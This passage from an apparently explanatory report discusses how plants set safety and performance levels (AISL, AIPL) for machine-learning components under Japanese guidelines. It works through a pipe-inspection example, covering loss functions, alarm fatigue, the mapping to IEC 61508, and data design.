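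Later work has found limits to the method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a large network can memorise the rare group and do no better on new data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare bird group between training and testing, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell considerably. A plant could have the same problem if its training data included only one type of snowy pipe and it later photographed another type.

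*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) points out that developers normally have to train a separate model for each level of priority they consider giving the worst group. The usual approach also doesn't extend directly to data where most group labels are missing, so a plant would need to know which group each of its old photographs belongs to.

The reported trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy is smaller for some newer variants. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested its method on census data with a shift in education levels. It reports that, of the methods compared, its own had the highest average accuracy (71.5%) and the highest worst-group accuracy (61.3%). This result comes from one dataset, and a worst-group accuracy of 61.3% would be poor for a safety task.

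### A loss function with severity built in

The worst group is the one with the highest loss, which need not be the one where errors do the most harm. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, put the harm into the loss directly. Their models sort medical images into several types of tissue or lesion, each of which counts as either benign or malignant. The loss for an image is:

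L = M(true type, predicted type) × cross-entropy

M is 20 when the model classifies a malignant image as benign and 5 when it classifies a benign image as malignant. It is 1 otherwise, including when the model misclassifies one benign type as another. Unlike a normal class weight, which depends only on the true type, M also depends on the model's current prediction.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained two networks, ResNet-50 and the newer transformer ViT-B16, on four datasets. They mainly compared the new loss with focal loss, a common method that gives more weight to cases where the model has low confidence. In the table, misses are the share of malignant images that the model classifies as benign. Accuracy counts only the exact type as correct. Each cell gives the result with focal loss, then with the new loss.

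| Images | Network | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | ResNet-50 | 0% → 0% | 99.5% → 99.3% |
| Brain scans | ViT-B16 | 0.20% → 0.10% | 99.0% → 98.6% |
| Breast tissue | ResNet-50 | 2.95% → 2.36% | 53.8% → 56.0% |
| Breast tissue | ViT-B16 | 0.89% → 0.59% | 54.8% → 47.8% |
| Prostate tissue | ResNet-50 | 9.07% → 6.23% | 63.6% → 69.3% |
| Prostate tissue | ViT-B16 | 10.69% → 0.81% | 71.1% → 57.8% |
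| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 39.41% → 18.24% | 80.9% → 76.1% |
| Skin lesions | ViT-B16 | 43.32% → 24.10% | 76.3% → 69.0% |

Misses fell in every case where there were any. Accuracy rose in two of the eight comparisons and fell in the other six. ResNet-50 detected 81.8% of malignant skin lesions, up from 60.6%, but its accuracy dropped by almost five percentage points.

The paper suggests that penalising dangerous errors improves accuracy on tissue images, because the diseases look distinct, but involves a trade-off on ambiguous images such as skin lesions. The table supports this only for ResNet-50. With ViT-B16, accuracy fell by 7 points on breast tissue and 13 on prostate tissue. The largest relative reduction in misses, 92.4% on prostate tissue, came with the largest fall in accuracy.

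The breast-tissue gain is also weaker than it looks, because macro-F1 rose only from 0.174 to 0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives each tissue type equal weight, so both versions must have done badly on most of the eight types.

In further tests on the skin images, the results depended heavily on the penalties. With M set to 20 for misses and 1 for false alarms, the miss rate fell to 3.58%, but macro-F1 also fell to 0.455, compared with 0.595 with the standard penalties and 0.692 with focal loss. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates conclude that this model had learned to label most images malignant. They advise setting the penalty for misses according to the severity of the disease, then adjusting the penalty for false alarms to keep the false-positive rate tolerable.

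The comparison methods don't include an ordinary model with a lower threshold, so it is unclear whether the new loss improved the ROC curve or mostly moved the models along it. The closest comparison is with ordinary class weights, which gave a miss rate of 25.73% and a macro-F1 of 0.633 on the skin images. The new loss had fewer misses and a lower macro-F1, so the two methods could be at different points on much the same trade-off.

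The number of extra false alarms is also uncertain. According to the paper's error counts for the skin images, misses fell from 121 to 56 and false alarms rose from 176 to 252. That would be about 1.2 extra false alarms for each extra malignant lesion found, compared with about 50 extra inspections for each extra pipe when moving from A to B. But the counts are inconsistent with the reported fall in accuracy. With confusions between similar types included, they add up to only about 2% more errors, whereas the fall in accuracy implies about 25% more.

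### How false alarms can cause misses

A ROC curve describes only the ML component, but people often have to act on the component's output. In the pipe use case, a tired or sceptical engineer checking a flagged image may dismiss a correct flag, and the plant misses a pipe the component had found.

Suppose the engineer wrongly dismisses a share d of the correct flags. The plant as a whole then misses 20 + 80d pipes under setting A and 2 + 98d under setting B. About ten flags in eleven are false under B, so the engineer may become careless there while making no mistakes under A. In that case, the two totals are equal when d under B is about 18%. Above that, B misses more pipes than A, even though the component has 98% recall. Within this range of settings, fewer false alarms would serve both requirements.

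Most of the evidence on whether people behave like this comes from hospitals, where staff call it alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites estimates of about 820 device alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, with more than 80% needing no clinical action. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms before and after receiving a manual on handling them. Before the manual, they silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61.1% of alarms without dealing with the cause. The share was 53.06% afterwards and 57.65% overall.

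These figures don't measure d, because silencing a false alarm may do no harm. Evidence linking the number of false alarms to people's behaviour is more useful. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites an American observational study in which nurses responded more slowly after more exposure to alarms that needed no action. In the paper's own survey, alarm fatigue correlated only weakly with the reasons nurses gave for missed care, and the paper notes that staffing and other conditions may matter too.

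*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that nurses' average fatigue score was 27.6 where fewer than 30% of alarms were false, and 35.4 where more than 70% were. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, links false alarms to mistrust, slower responses and disabled alarms.

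Much of this research relies on one-time surveys, so it can't establish how many real emergencies staff miss because of false alarms, but it makes the effect plausible enough for a plant to test. The closest parallel is probably the council's abnormality detector, which alerts operators while they run the plant. The council limits false alarms to save operators' time, but if frequent false alarms also make operators slower to respond, the same limit helps with risk avoidance.

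The benefit depends on how the plant reduces false alarms. A better model can reduce them without adding misses. A higher threshold usually adds some misses, so it helps only if the engineer's closer attention saves more pipes than the extra misses lose. A plant can measure that attention by mixing images with known answers into the engineer's normal work and counting how many correct flags the engineer dismisses. In other systems, false alarms are dangerous even without fatigue, as when a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

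### Choosing the measure of performance

Sometimes the conflict comes from how a team measures performance. Suppose the pipe plant accepts at most two misses per hundred, so B is acceptable and A is not. The table shows four performance targets the plant might add. The last target compares each setting with a plant where engineers inspect all 10,000 pipes.

| Performance target | Setting A | Setting B |
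|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 95% | 98.81%, met | 90.08%, not met |
| Precision of at least 20% | 44.7%, met | 9.0%, not met |
| False-positive rate of at most 10% | 1%, met | 10%, met |
| At least 80% fewer inspections | 98.2% fewer, met | 89.1% fewer, met |

The two requirements conflict when the performance target is for accuracy or precision, because B, the only setting with few enough misses, fails to meet that target. With either of the other targets, B meets both requirements. It cuts inspections from 10,000 to 1,088 while finding 98 of the 100 pipes that need one.

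The Liaison Council's performance requirement for pipe images doesn't include accuracy, so B's low accuracy is no reason to reject it. A system that flags nothing would meet the targets for accuracy and fewer inspections, but it would exceed the separate limit on misses.

A team can also pick a performance measure that hides a conflict. AIST lists recall as a possible performance indicator. If a team used only recall, every reduction in misses would also count as better performance. Flagging all 10,000 pipes would then score perfectly on both requirements, even though it would save no work.

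To avoid this, the plant should choose its measure based on what its staff need, before it knows which model will pass. If the maintenance crew can visit only 500 pipes in each round, B's 1,088 inspections are too many, even though that is a large reduction from 10,000. Precision matters more for the abnormality detector, because operators who find that nine in ten alarms are false may stop taking the real ones seriously.

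## How is the target for risk avoidance set?

The pipe plant's limit of two misses per hundred was arbitrary. In the two Japanese guidelines, a team first chooses an AI Safety Level (AISL), based on how much harm a misjudgment could do and how well people could prevent that harm. The team sets a permitted error rate later, if at all.

### The seven levels

AIST modelled the levels on a scale from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as a valve that cuts off the feed to a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). For a safety function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure between 0.01 and 0.1 per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the function has to act. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function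 fails on average less than once in 10,000 demands.

The AISL scale has seven levels. AISL 1 to 4 correspond to SIL 1 to 4, though Oiwa calls the match rough. AISL 0, 0.1 and 0.2 subdivide the range below SIL 1, which functional safety engineers treat as a single class, "no SIL".

According to the Liaison Council, that class needs dividing because machine-learning developers need some guidance even where the safety standards require nothing. Conventional software with no SIL has no special safety requirements, but it still goes through standard quality control, which engineers understand. Machine learning has no equally established methods. The decimals only show the order of the levels, so AISL 0.2 is stricter than AISL 0.1 but not twice as strict. AISL 0 still requires ordinary quality control.

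Oiwa describes AISLs as setting how intensively a team must manage the development process. They don't set an error rate, so two plants could both work to AISL 0.2 and accept quite different miss rates.

AIST does not expect anyone to assign AISL 4 or 3 directly to an ML component, and tells a team that arrives at either level to reconsider the design of the whole system. The council also rules out AISL 2, which leaves plants with levels 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Even at AISL 1, a plant can use the component as a SIL 1 safety function only if the plant conforms to IEC 61508.

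### From a hazard to a level

Under the council's procedure, a plant first decides whether it needs a SIL assessment of the whole safety-related system that will contain the ML component. In a SIL assessment, engineers work out what could go wrong, how much protection each danger requires, and which part of the system will provide it. A plant normally needs one if its equipment falls under the functional safety standards.

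A plant can skip the new assessment in two cases. The first is when it has already confirmed its safety with an established method, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers what each departure from normal operation could lead to. For example, the HAZOP may have found no dangerous scenarios, or the ML system may neither start nor pass on any of the dangers the study found. The second is when independent safety systems of proven reliability keep the equipment safe whatever the component does.

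If a plant has no SIL assessment, its level comes from a table that plots the severity of harm against people's ability to avoid it. Some cells contain an asterisk instead of a level, which means that the plant needs a SIL assessment after all, or that its design has to change and the process has to start again.

If the table gives 0.2, the plant can lower the value to 0.1 by having an external safety mechanism. This is conventional hardware or software that monitors the ML component's output and limits or overrides it. The mechanism must run all the time, and its design must follow from a SIL assessment. If the mechanism is software, the council asks for particular care to keep it independent of the ML component.

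A plant that does carry out a SIL assessment identifies the SIL that falls to the ML component and converts it:

| Result for the ML component | AISL |
|---|---|
| SIL 2 or higher | None: redesign the system and start again |
| SIL 1 | 1 |
| No SIL, and the table gives a level | The level in the table |
| No SIL, and the table gives an asterisk | 0.2 |

In the last case, the council lets the SIL assessment overrule the table because the assessment is more rigorous. The plant must still use 0.2, the strictest of the three levels below 1.

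### The table of severity and avoidability

This is a simplified version of the council's table. The last three columns describe how the plant uses the component's output.

| Possible injury | Direct loss | Plant acts on the output directly | A person confirms each output | Output only informs a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or many serious injuries | 100 million yen or more | * | * | * |
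| Serious injury, or minor injury that needs medical attention | 10 million yen or more | * | * | 0.2 |
| Scratches that need no medical attention | Under 10 million yen | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Same, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | Same | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | Insignificant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plant uses the most severe row that applies. A failure that would hurt nobody but cost 150 million yen to repair therefore belongs in the top row, along with fatal accidents.

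Direct loss covers repair, replacement, cleaning, disposal, environmental remediation and emergency response. It excludes lost production and other indirect costs. The plant may choose whether to count these, but the council considers that the plant must count them if the system is being introduced partly to prevent them, for instance by avoiding shutdowns. The full table describes indirect losses only in words, from a minor loss of profit to a threat to the company's survival.

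The plant can also take account of protections that don't depend on the ML component, if it can justify their reliability. Suppose a model predicts how a machine will deteriorate over several months, while a separate sensor reliably detects any dangerous fault. If the sensor rules out injury and direct loss, the model's AISL is 0.

The council uses an asterisk where the demand for safety may be too strong for current machine learning and quality methods to meet, and a simple table may therefore be the wrong tool. The asterisk doesn't stand for a very high level.

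The council's asterisks replace the levels of 1 or more in AIST's third edition, which has one table for injuries and another for economic losses. For example, AIST gives level 1 for a serious injury that human oversight could prevent, where the council's table has an asterisk. A plant can therefore reach AISL 1 only through a SIL assessment. The levels below 1 are the same in both, except that AIST gives 0.1 instead of 0 when nobody can prevent a misjudgment but no economic damage is likely.

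The two documents also describe human involvement differently. AIST's most lenient column is for systems that always need a human check or manual operation. The council puts a system in the middle column if a person confirms every output, and keeps the most lenient column for components that make no decisions. If both wordings are taken literally, a component that could cause a serious injury, with a person confirming each output, is at AISL 0.2 under AIST's but gets an asterisk under the council's.

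Both sets of rows reflect what one industry regards as serious. Kawai, Onodera and colleagues (2024), in *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, describe a draft that adapts the plant-safety guidelines to nuclear power. They changed the procedure for setting the AISL because nuclear risks and their levels do not always match those of general industry. They kept the idea of a quick assessment based on severity and avoidability, and planned to try the new procedure on actual AI systems.

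### Working through the pipe example

If a leak from a missed pipe could seriously injure a worker but would not kill or disable anyone, the pipe inspector belongs in the second row.

Finding the right column takes more care because a person checks the output, but only for images marked "visual inspection required". This check can catch false alarms but not misses, which are what would cause the injury. The plant therefore acts directly on the output for this hazard, and the corresponding cell contains an asterisk.

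The plant can respond by doing a SIL assessment. If the component gets SIL 1, the plant builds it to AISL 1. If it gets no SIL, the level is 0.2, and if it gets SIL 2 or higher, the plant has to change the design.

The plant can also change the design straight away so that the component no longer makes the decision. The component could, for instance, mark suspicious areas on each photograph and leave the engineer to judge whether the pipe needs a visit. The level is then 0.2. Having an engineer confirm every output, including "not required", isn't enough, because the middle column has an asterisk too.

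The plant might add a conventional program that orders an inspection whenever the last measured wall thickness was below a limit, regardless of what the engineer and the component concluded from the photograph. If this program meets the council's conditions for an external safety mechanism, the level falls to 0.1.

This lower level gives the plant less of the benefit it wanted. At setting B, the engineer can ignore the 8,912 images that the component doesn't flag, but in the new design the engineer has to judge all 10,000. The plant may still benefit, since looking at a photograph is much quicker than putting up scaffolding, but it no longer saves the time spent looking at photographs.

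The level also depends on what is in the pipe. If a leak of flammable gas could kill someone, the plant is in the top row, where every cell has an asterisk, so it needs a SIL assessment whatever the engineer's role. If a leak of cooling water would hurt nobody and cost almost nothing, the level is 0. Both cases could involve the same component with the same miss rate, which is one reason the council requires a separate assessment for each plant that uses a component. A plant that wants one model for all its pipes would have to build it to the level required for the most dangerous ones, or keep those pipes out of the system.

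### Why plants may not assign SIL 2 to an ML component

The council ruled out SIL 2 or higher for ML components because, given the state of international discussions on functional safety in March 2021, it considered the risk too great. It promised to follow those discussions in later revisions.

A trained component learns from data that are a sample of reality, so nobody can make it right every time. Plant owners still tend to ask for 100% accuracy because they are used to treating complete safety as the goal, and the council observes that this can stall a project. The council prefers to accept that ML components are hard to make very safe on their own, and to have conventional systems and people do more of the risk reduction. Barring SIL 2 forces designers to take this approach.

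In conventional safety engineering, two independent channels can together reach a higher level than either reaches alone. The council also thinks plants can't yet rely on this with several ML components, and it assesses a group of models that vote on an answer as a single component. That seems sensible, because models trained on the same photographs are likely to miss the same pipes. If two models each missed 10% of the bad pipes independently, they would both miss only 1% of them. But if snow causes the misses, both models could miss the same 10%.

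Oiwa's point that a fix for one risk in a trained model can undo the protection against another is a further reason for caution.

Still, the bar does not distinguish between a large image network and a small model with two inputs whose behaviour an engineer could check completely. It also applies equally to components that developers have tested extensively and those they have barely tested. AIST's tables, which allow AISL 2 in some cells, leave more room for such differences.

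### Have later standards changed the position?

The international discussions that the council mentioned have since produced one general document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, published on 8 January 2024. AIST's project contributed to it. It is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so it can't by itself authorise anyone to use an ML component at SIL 2.

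The report's introduction, which is unchanged in India's adopted version, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), distinguishes two cases that the council's bar does not. Where scientists understand how a model's inputs relate to its output, the model can be transparent and complete enough for developers to show that it is compatible with functional safety requirements. Developers often turn to machine learning because they lack that understanding, and then compatibility is hard to show. A model that predicts pipe wear from flow rate and chemistry might be closer to the first case, while one that judges corrosion from photographs is clearly in the second.

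The introduction also warns that a model keeps learning mostly from common cases and may drift away from rare but critical ones. Each update takes it further from the behaviour that engineers tested. This is the same weakness of averages as in the pipe example. It affects a safety level because an assessment made before an update may not hold afterwards.

TR 5469 classifies AI technology by how well it could comply with existing standards and by how its use affects the system, rather than setting one limit for all machine learning. It ranks the combinations by risk, using words rather than numbers. Nemko, a certification company, lists the lack of quantitative SIL mappings for AI among TR 5469's limitations.

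ISO/IEC is preparing a second set of documents, the *Artificial intelligence* series TS 22440. Part 1, which will contain requirements, was registered as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, plants have no new international rule to compare with the council's. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI and safety, but only in road vehicles, which have their own scale of integrity levels.

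The bar in the plant-safety guidelines therefore still reflects the discussions of March 2021. A plant that wanted to argue for SIL 2 today could use TR 5469 to organise its case, but it would need its own evidence and would be departing from the official advice.

### When does the target become a number?

A plant has to name its risk-avoidance requirement before it sets a level, but the council doesn't ask for a figure at that point, so "reduce the miss rate as far as possible" is enough. The plant can first set a figure during the SIL assessment or the check of other safety systems, if engineers find out how often the component can fail without making the whole system too dangerous. Otherwise, the plant and its supplier agree on figures while they build the component, once they have trial results and know what data they can get.

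For a component at SIL 1, the council suggests a reference range of 0.01 to 0.1 failures per demand. If each pipe that needs inspection counts as a demand, setting A's miss rate of 20% is outside the range and setting B's 2% is inside it. But the range transfers poorly to software, so it is a weak justification for the limit of two misses per hundred.

This measure from IEC 61508 was designed with hardware in mind. A worn valve sticks only some of the time, so engineers can estimate how often it sticks. Software normally repeats a mistake when given the same input in the same state, and a trained model that wrongly clears a photograph will usually clear it again. Its 2% miss rate depends on the mix of photographs it receives. If both of B's misses were among 10 snowy pipes, the miss rate would be 20% in snow and zero otherwise, and a plant with a long winter would have a much higher miss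 rate than the average suggests.

For this reason, the software part of IEC 61508 lists development techniques for each SIL, with more demanding ones at higher levels, instead of setting a failure probability. The council acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and expects plants to adjust any figure they borrow based on trial results.

Whether a model meets a SIL also depends on what counts as a demand. IEC 61508 uses failures per demand only for functions needed at most once a year. For functions needed more often, it uses dangerous failures per hour, and the upper limit for SIL 1 is 0.00001. Suppose the plant inspects its pipes once a year. If it treats each pipe as separate equipment, demands are rare and B's 2% is within the SIL 1 range. If it treats the inspector as one safety function, there are 100 demands a year. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, B's two misses are then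 about 0.00023 failures per hour, or 23 times the limit. The component is the same in both cases, so a plant that quotes a SIL figure for its model should also say what it counted as a demand.

A figure can still be useful because the plant can test against it, and because it exposes disagreements that "as far as possible" would hide. But the plant should derive the figure from the harm at that site and the other protections there. The range for SIL 1 can serve as a rough check on the result.

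### How well does the table rank risks?

The council deliberately left a probability column out of the AISL table. To keep the assessment simple and focused on safety, it assumed that every harmful event has the highest probability that engineers would consider in a SIL assessment.

The consequences can be odd, as in this invented example of two components that only inform a person's judgment and could not injure anyone. One could cause 9 million yen of damage about ten times a year, and the other 11 million yen about once a century.

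| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss each time | 9 million yen | 11 million yen |
| Frequency | 10 times a year | Once in 100 years |
| Expected loss per year | 90 million yen | 110,000 yen |
| AISL | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first component is expected to cost about 800 times as much per year, but it has the lower level. The boundary at 10 million yen worsens this by separating two losses of almost the same size. Losses of 11 million and 99 million yen both fall in the row above that boundary and are treated the same.

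Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a few classes of severity with a few classes of probability and gives each cell a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox also found that matrices can do worse than chance when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern in a plant.

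His criticism applies only in part to the AISL table, which combines severity with avoidability rather than probability, so it can't put a hazard in the wrong probability class. But the table has the same coarse severity classes, and it doesn't account for severe accidents tending to be rarer.

The best defence of the table is that its errors about probability are mostly on the safe side. Since the council set each level for frequent events, a rare hazard gets a level that is too high. The owner of the second component will do more work than the risk justifies, which wastes money but endangers no one. The first component's level already allows for frequent losses, although ten a year may be more than the council had in mind. A plant with a detailed SIL assessment can also correct the result, for example by replacing an asterisk with 0.2.

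So the table is a reasonable way for a plant to decide whether it can use a simple procedure or needs a full assessment. It is a poor guide to which of several projects deserves the most money, and a plant deciding that should estimate frequencies and expected losses separately. A company whose component could make the same mistake at several sites at once should do so too. The council tells such a company to treat the harm as if it happened more often at a single site, but a higher frequency doesn't change the level in the table.

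The caution doesn't extend to the other inputs. A plant that ignores lost production, or estimates a repair at 9.5 million yen when 12 million is just as likely, will get a lower level. The engineer's role matters even more. If a component that could cause a serious injury only informs someone's judgment instead of making decisions, its entry in the table changes from an asterisk to 0.2, no matter how many of its errors that person catches. An engineer judging 10,000 photographs, 9,900 of them of sound pipes, may soon start to agree with whatever the component suggests.

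The strictness of the first column could encourage plants to add human checks in name only. A fully automatic system that could at worst scratch a worker gets an asterisk, unless the worker could easily avoid the scratch. If someone signs off each output, the level is 0.2 and the plant avoids a SIL assessment. Before claiming the lower level, a plant should test the check with known images, as it would for alarm fatigue. For this test, the images should show corroded pipes, with the component's output set to "not required".

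## How do the two levels become one set of build requirements?

An AISL covers only risk avoidance, so a plant also gives the same ML component an AI Performance Level (AIPL). The Liaison Council tells developers to convert each level into an internal quality level from 1 to 3 and to build the component to the higher of the two. AIST's general guideline uses the same conversion.

The AIPL describes how binding a performance target is. At AIPL 2, the system can't sensibly operate without reaching the target, or a contract requires the target to be met. At AIPL 1, developers try their best to reach the target but may fall short, for instance because they can improve the component during a trial period. At AIPL 0, nobody has chosen a performance measure yet. The council, unlike AIST, also assigns AIPL 2 to a best-effort target if it requires high performance.

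AISL 0.1 and AIPL 1 both convert to internal level 1. AISL 0.2 and AIPL 2 convert to level 2, and AISL 1 converts to level 3. AISL 0 and AIPL 0 add no requirements to ordinary quality control. The table gives the result for every pair.

| | AIPL 0 | AIPL 1 | AIPL 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISL 0 | None | 1 | 2 |
| AISL 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AISL 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AISL 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Performance is the stricter requirement in three of the twelve pairs: AISL 0 with AIPL 1 or 2, and AISL 0.1 with AIPL 2. Only the risk avoidance target can raise a component to level 3. For the higher risk avoidance levels, AISL 2 to 4, AIST expects developers to do more than level 3 requires but mostly leaves the extra requirements for later work.

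### Three pairs worked through

The council illustrates the rule with the abnormality detector, which is set at AISL 0.1 and AIPL 1. Both convert to level 1, so developers build to level 1. The detector learns what normal operation looks like and reports departures from it, so developers need thorough samples of normal operation but don't have to collect data on every kind of abnormality.

The redesigned pipe inspector only marks suspicious areas for an engineer to judge, and its AISL is 0.2. If the plant hopes the component will mark no more than 10% of sound pipes but would accept a worse result at first, the AIPL is 1. Developers then build to level 2 because of risk avoidance.

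The plant then adds an external safety mechanism, the conventional program that checks wall thickness, and the AISL falls to 0.1. But the plant also writes the 10% limit into its contract with the supplier, which raises the AIPL to 2, so the component stays at level 2. The program has made the plant safer but has saved the supplier very little development work. If the contract had described 10% as an aim, the supplier could have built to level 1.

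### What developers do at each level

The internal qualities are the same for every ML component, so a team doesn't have to devise its own. AIST lists nine in its third edition:

| Internal quality | What developers aim to do |
|---|---|
| Problem domain analysis | Identify the situations the component will meet in use, especially risky ones |
| Data design | Decide which combinations of situations the data must include |
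| Coverage of datasets | Collect enough varied data for each of those combinations |
| Uniformity of datasets | Keep situations in the proportions in which they occur in use |
| Adequacy of data | Remove wrong, outdated or inconsistently labelled data |
| Correctness of the trained model | Get the right answers on the data they have |
| Stability of the trained model | Get the right answers on inputs outside those data |
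| Reliability of the underlying software | Make sure the conventional programs for training and running the model work |
| Maintainability in operation | Keep up the other qualities while the system is in use |

The eight in the plant-safety guidelines are the same apart from some of the names, but without adequacy of data.

The next table shows how the work grows with the level for three of the nine.

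| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data design | Include each major risk factor and the serious combinations | Combine the most important risk factors with every value of the other attributes | Set a coverage standard on engineering grounds, such as all pairs or all triples |
| Correctness | Decide before validation how to deal with misses and false alarms | Also fix the measures and pass marks before validation, and test on additional data | Also test the whole system, especially in risky cases |
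| Stability | Use and record common methods of preventing overfitting | Record results on slightly altered inputs | Provide a formal guarantee for inputs outside the dataset |

An attribute in the first row is anything that varies between inputs, such as the weather or the time of day. At level 2, if snow is one of the most important risk factors for the pipe inspector, its developers need photographs of snow on insulated pipes, not just separate photographs of snow and of insulated pipes.

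Developers settle for covering pairs of attribute values because covering every complete combination is seldom possible. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) gives the example of a fictional camera system for cars. It describes each image by seven attributes with three to six values each, which makes 54,000 complete combinations, but the sample has only about 2,000 images. There are 492 pairs of values (AIST gives 542, which doesn't match its own list), and every image contains 21 of them. Even so, the sample includes only four images with bright light and a red traffic signal, and none with bright light and a yellow one.

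The stability row shows how much harder the requirements can become at level 3. In 2023, AIST described methods for certifying that a model resists deliberately altered inputs as recent research that developers might be able to use in future. A pipe-inspection component at AISL 1 would therefore need a guarantee that AIST did not regard as established practice. The council lets developers account for a requirement by explaining why it does not apply, but being unable to meet it is a poor explanation when the component will process photographs it was not trained on.

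### Coverage against uniformity

For most of the internal qualities, each level includes the work of the level below, so building to the higher level also satisfies the lower one. Uniformity is the exception, because risk avoidance requires plenty of data on rare dangerous situations, while average performance usually benefits from data in natural proportions.

AIST gives the example of snow in Tokyo, which falls on one or two days a year. A self-driving car must still recognise traffic signals on those days, so its developers may need a share of snowy images that is higher than the share of snowy days. A shop loses little if its sales forecasts are wrong on those days. If the developers of its forecasting system emphasise snow, the forecasts for other days may get worse and reduce the average profit.

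More data would resolve the conflict in principle, but the amount needed can quickly become impractical. AIST points out that if developers need 100 examples of an event that occurs once in a million inputs, a dataset that keeps the natural proportions would need 100 million examples.

AIST therefore gives uniformity separate grades for safety (LvS) and performance (LvE), and the council keeps them:

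| Grade | Level that requires it | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| LvS1 | AISL 0.1 | Check that risky cases have enough data and, if they don't, consider concentrating training on rare cases |
| LvS2 | AISL 0.2 or 1 | Also estimate how often each risky case occurs and plan the amount of data for it in advance |
| LvE1 | AIPL 1 | Draw samples without bias and record how |
| LvE2 | AIPL 2 | Also estimate how often situations occur and check the dataset as a whole against those estimates |

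Developers meet both an LvS grade and an LvE grade instead of taking the higher of the two. The pipe inspector needs LvS2 and LvE1 at AISL 0.2 and AIPL 1, but LvS1 and LvE2 at AISL 0.1 and AIPL 2. The component is at level 2 in both cases, but its developers have to plan the rare cases more carefully in the first and watch the overall proportions more closely in the second.

AIST has no formula for balancing the two levels. Its most specific instruction is that developers who must meet LvE2 and want to concentrate on rare cases should consider how less training on the other cases would affect the quality of the whole system.

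### A small data-design example

In this invented example, 2% of a plant's photographs show snow, and 1% of pipes need inspection whether or not there is snow, so one photograph in 5,000 shows a snowy pipe that needs inspection. The plant wants 100 such photographs for training, the threshold AIST uses for rare cases in its driving example. If it collected photographs in their natural proportions, it would have to label 500,000 to get them, but it can afford to label only 20,000.

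| Photographs | Natural proportions | More snowy pipes that need inspection | More snow of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no snow | 19,404 | 19,308 | 9,900 |
| Sound, snow | 396 | 396 | 9,900 |
| Needs inspection, no snow | 196 | 196 | 100 |
| Needs inspection, snow | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of snowy pipes that need inspection | 1% | 20% | 1% |

The middle design replaces only 96 photographs, less than 0.5% of the set, so the set still looks close to natural. But one in five of its snowy photographs shows a pipe that needs inspection, compared with one in a hundred in reality. A model could learn that snow is a sign of corrosion and then flag sound pipes whenever it snows.

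The last design avoids this by adding sound snowy pipes as well. But half of its photographs are snowy, and it has only about half as many snow-free pipes that need inspection. Most of the plant's dangerous pipes are free of snow, so this design could add more misses than it prevents.

A plant can reduce the conflict by choosing the variety of its data separately from their weight. It could collect the middle design's 100 photographs of snowy pipes but count each as 1/25 of a photograph in the loss function. Together they would weigh as much as the four in the natural set, but the model would still learn from 100 different photographs. Copying the four photographs 25 times would add weight without adding variety. If misses in snow remained too common, the plant could raise the weight above 1/25 and check how the number of false alarms changed.

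This is probably the best starting point for the pipe inspector, but a large network that fits nearly all its training images may change little when some images are given more weight. The plant should therefore test the model on photographs in their natural proportions, and test it separately on snowy pipes. AIST allows for different proportions in training and testing.

The plant may not be able to find 100 snowy pipes that need inspection. The council suggests using simulators when measured data are unbalanced. For coverage at level 1, AIST lets developers relax the standard when they can't get enough data for a case, as long as they record what they must check later in tests of the whole system.

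### Counting cases can mislead

In the driving example, AIST shows how a team might check whether its attempts at coverage have distorted a dataset. The team compares the dataset with a reference set from another source and decides how much difference to allow. Normal lighting makes up 53.05% of the example's images and 62.15% of the reference set, while bright light makes up 5.21% and 2.75%, respectively.

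The share of normal lighting differs from the reference set by 9.1 percentage points, and the share of bright light by about 2.5. In relative terms, though, bright light differs more. It is almost twice as common as in the reference set, while normal lighting is only about 15% less common. A single allowance of, say, five percentage points would flag normal lighting and pass bright light. A team should compare ratios as well as differences for rare cases, which matter most to risk avoidance.

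A dataset can also reach a count of 100 too easily, by including similar images of the same scene. AIST suggests finding more images of a rare case by taking video frames from one second before and after an existing image. Three frames of the same wet windscreen add less information than images of three different wet windscreens. They can also inflate test results if some go into the training data and others into the test data.

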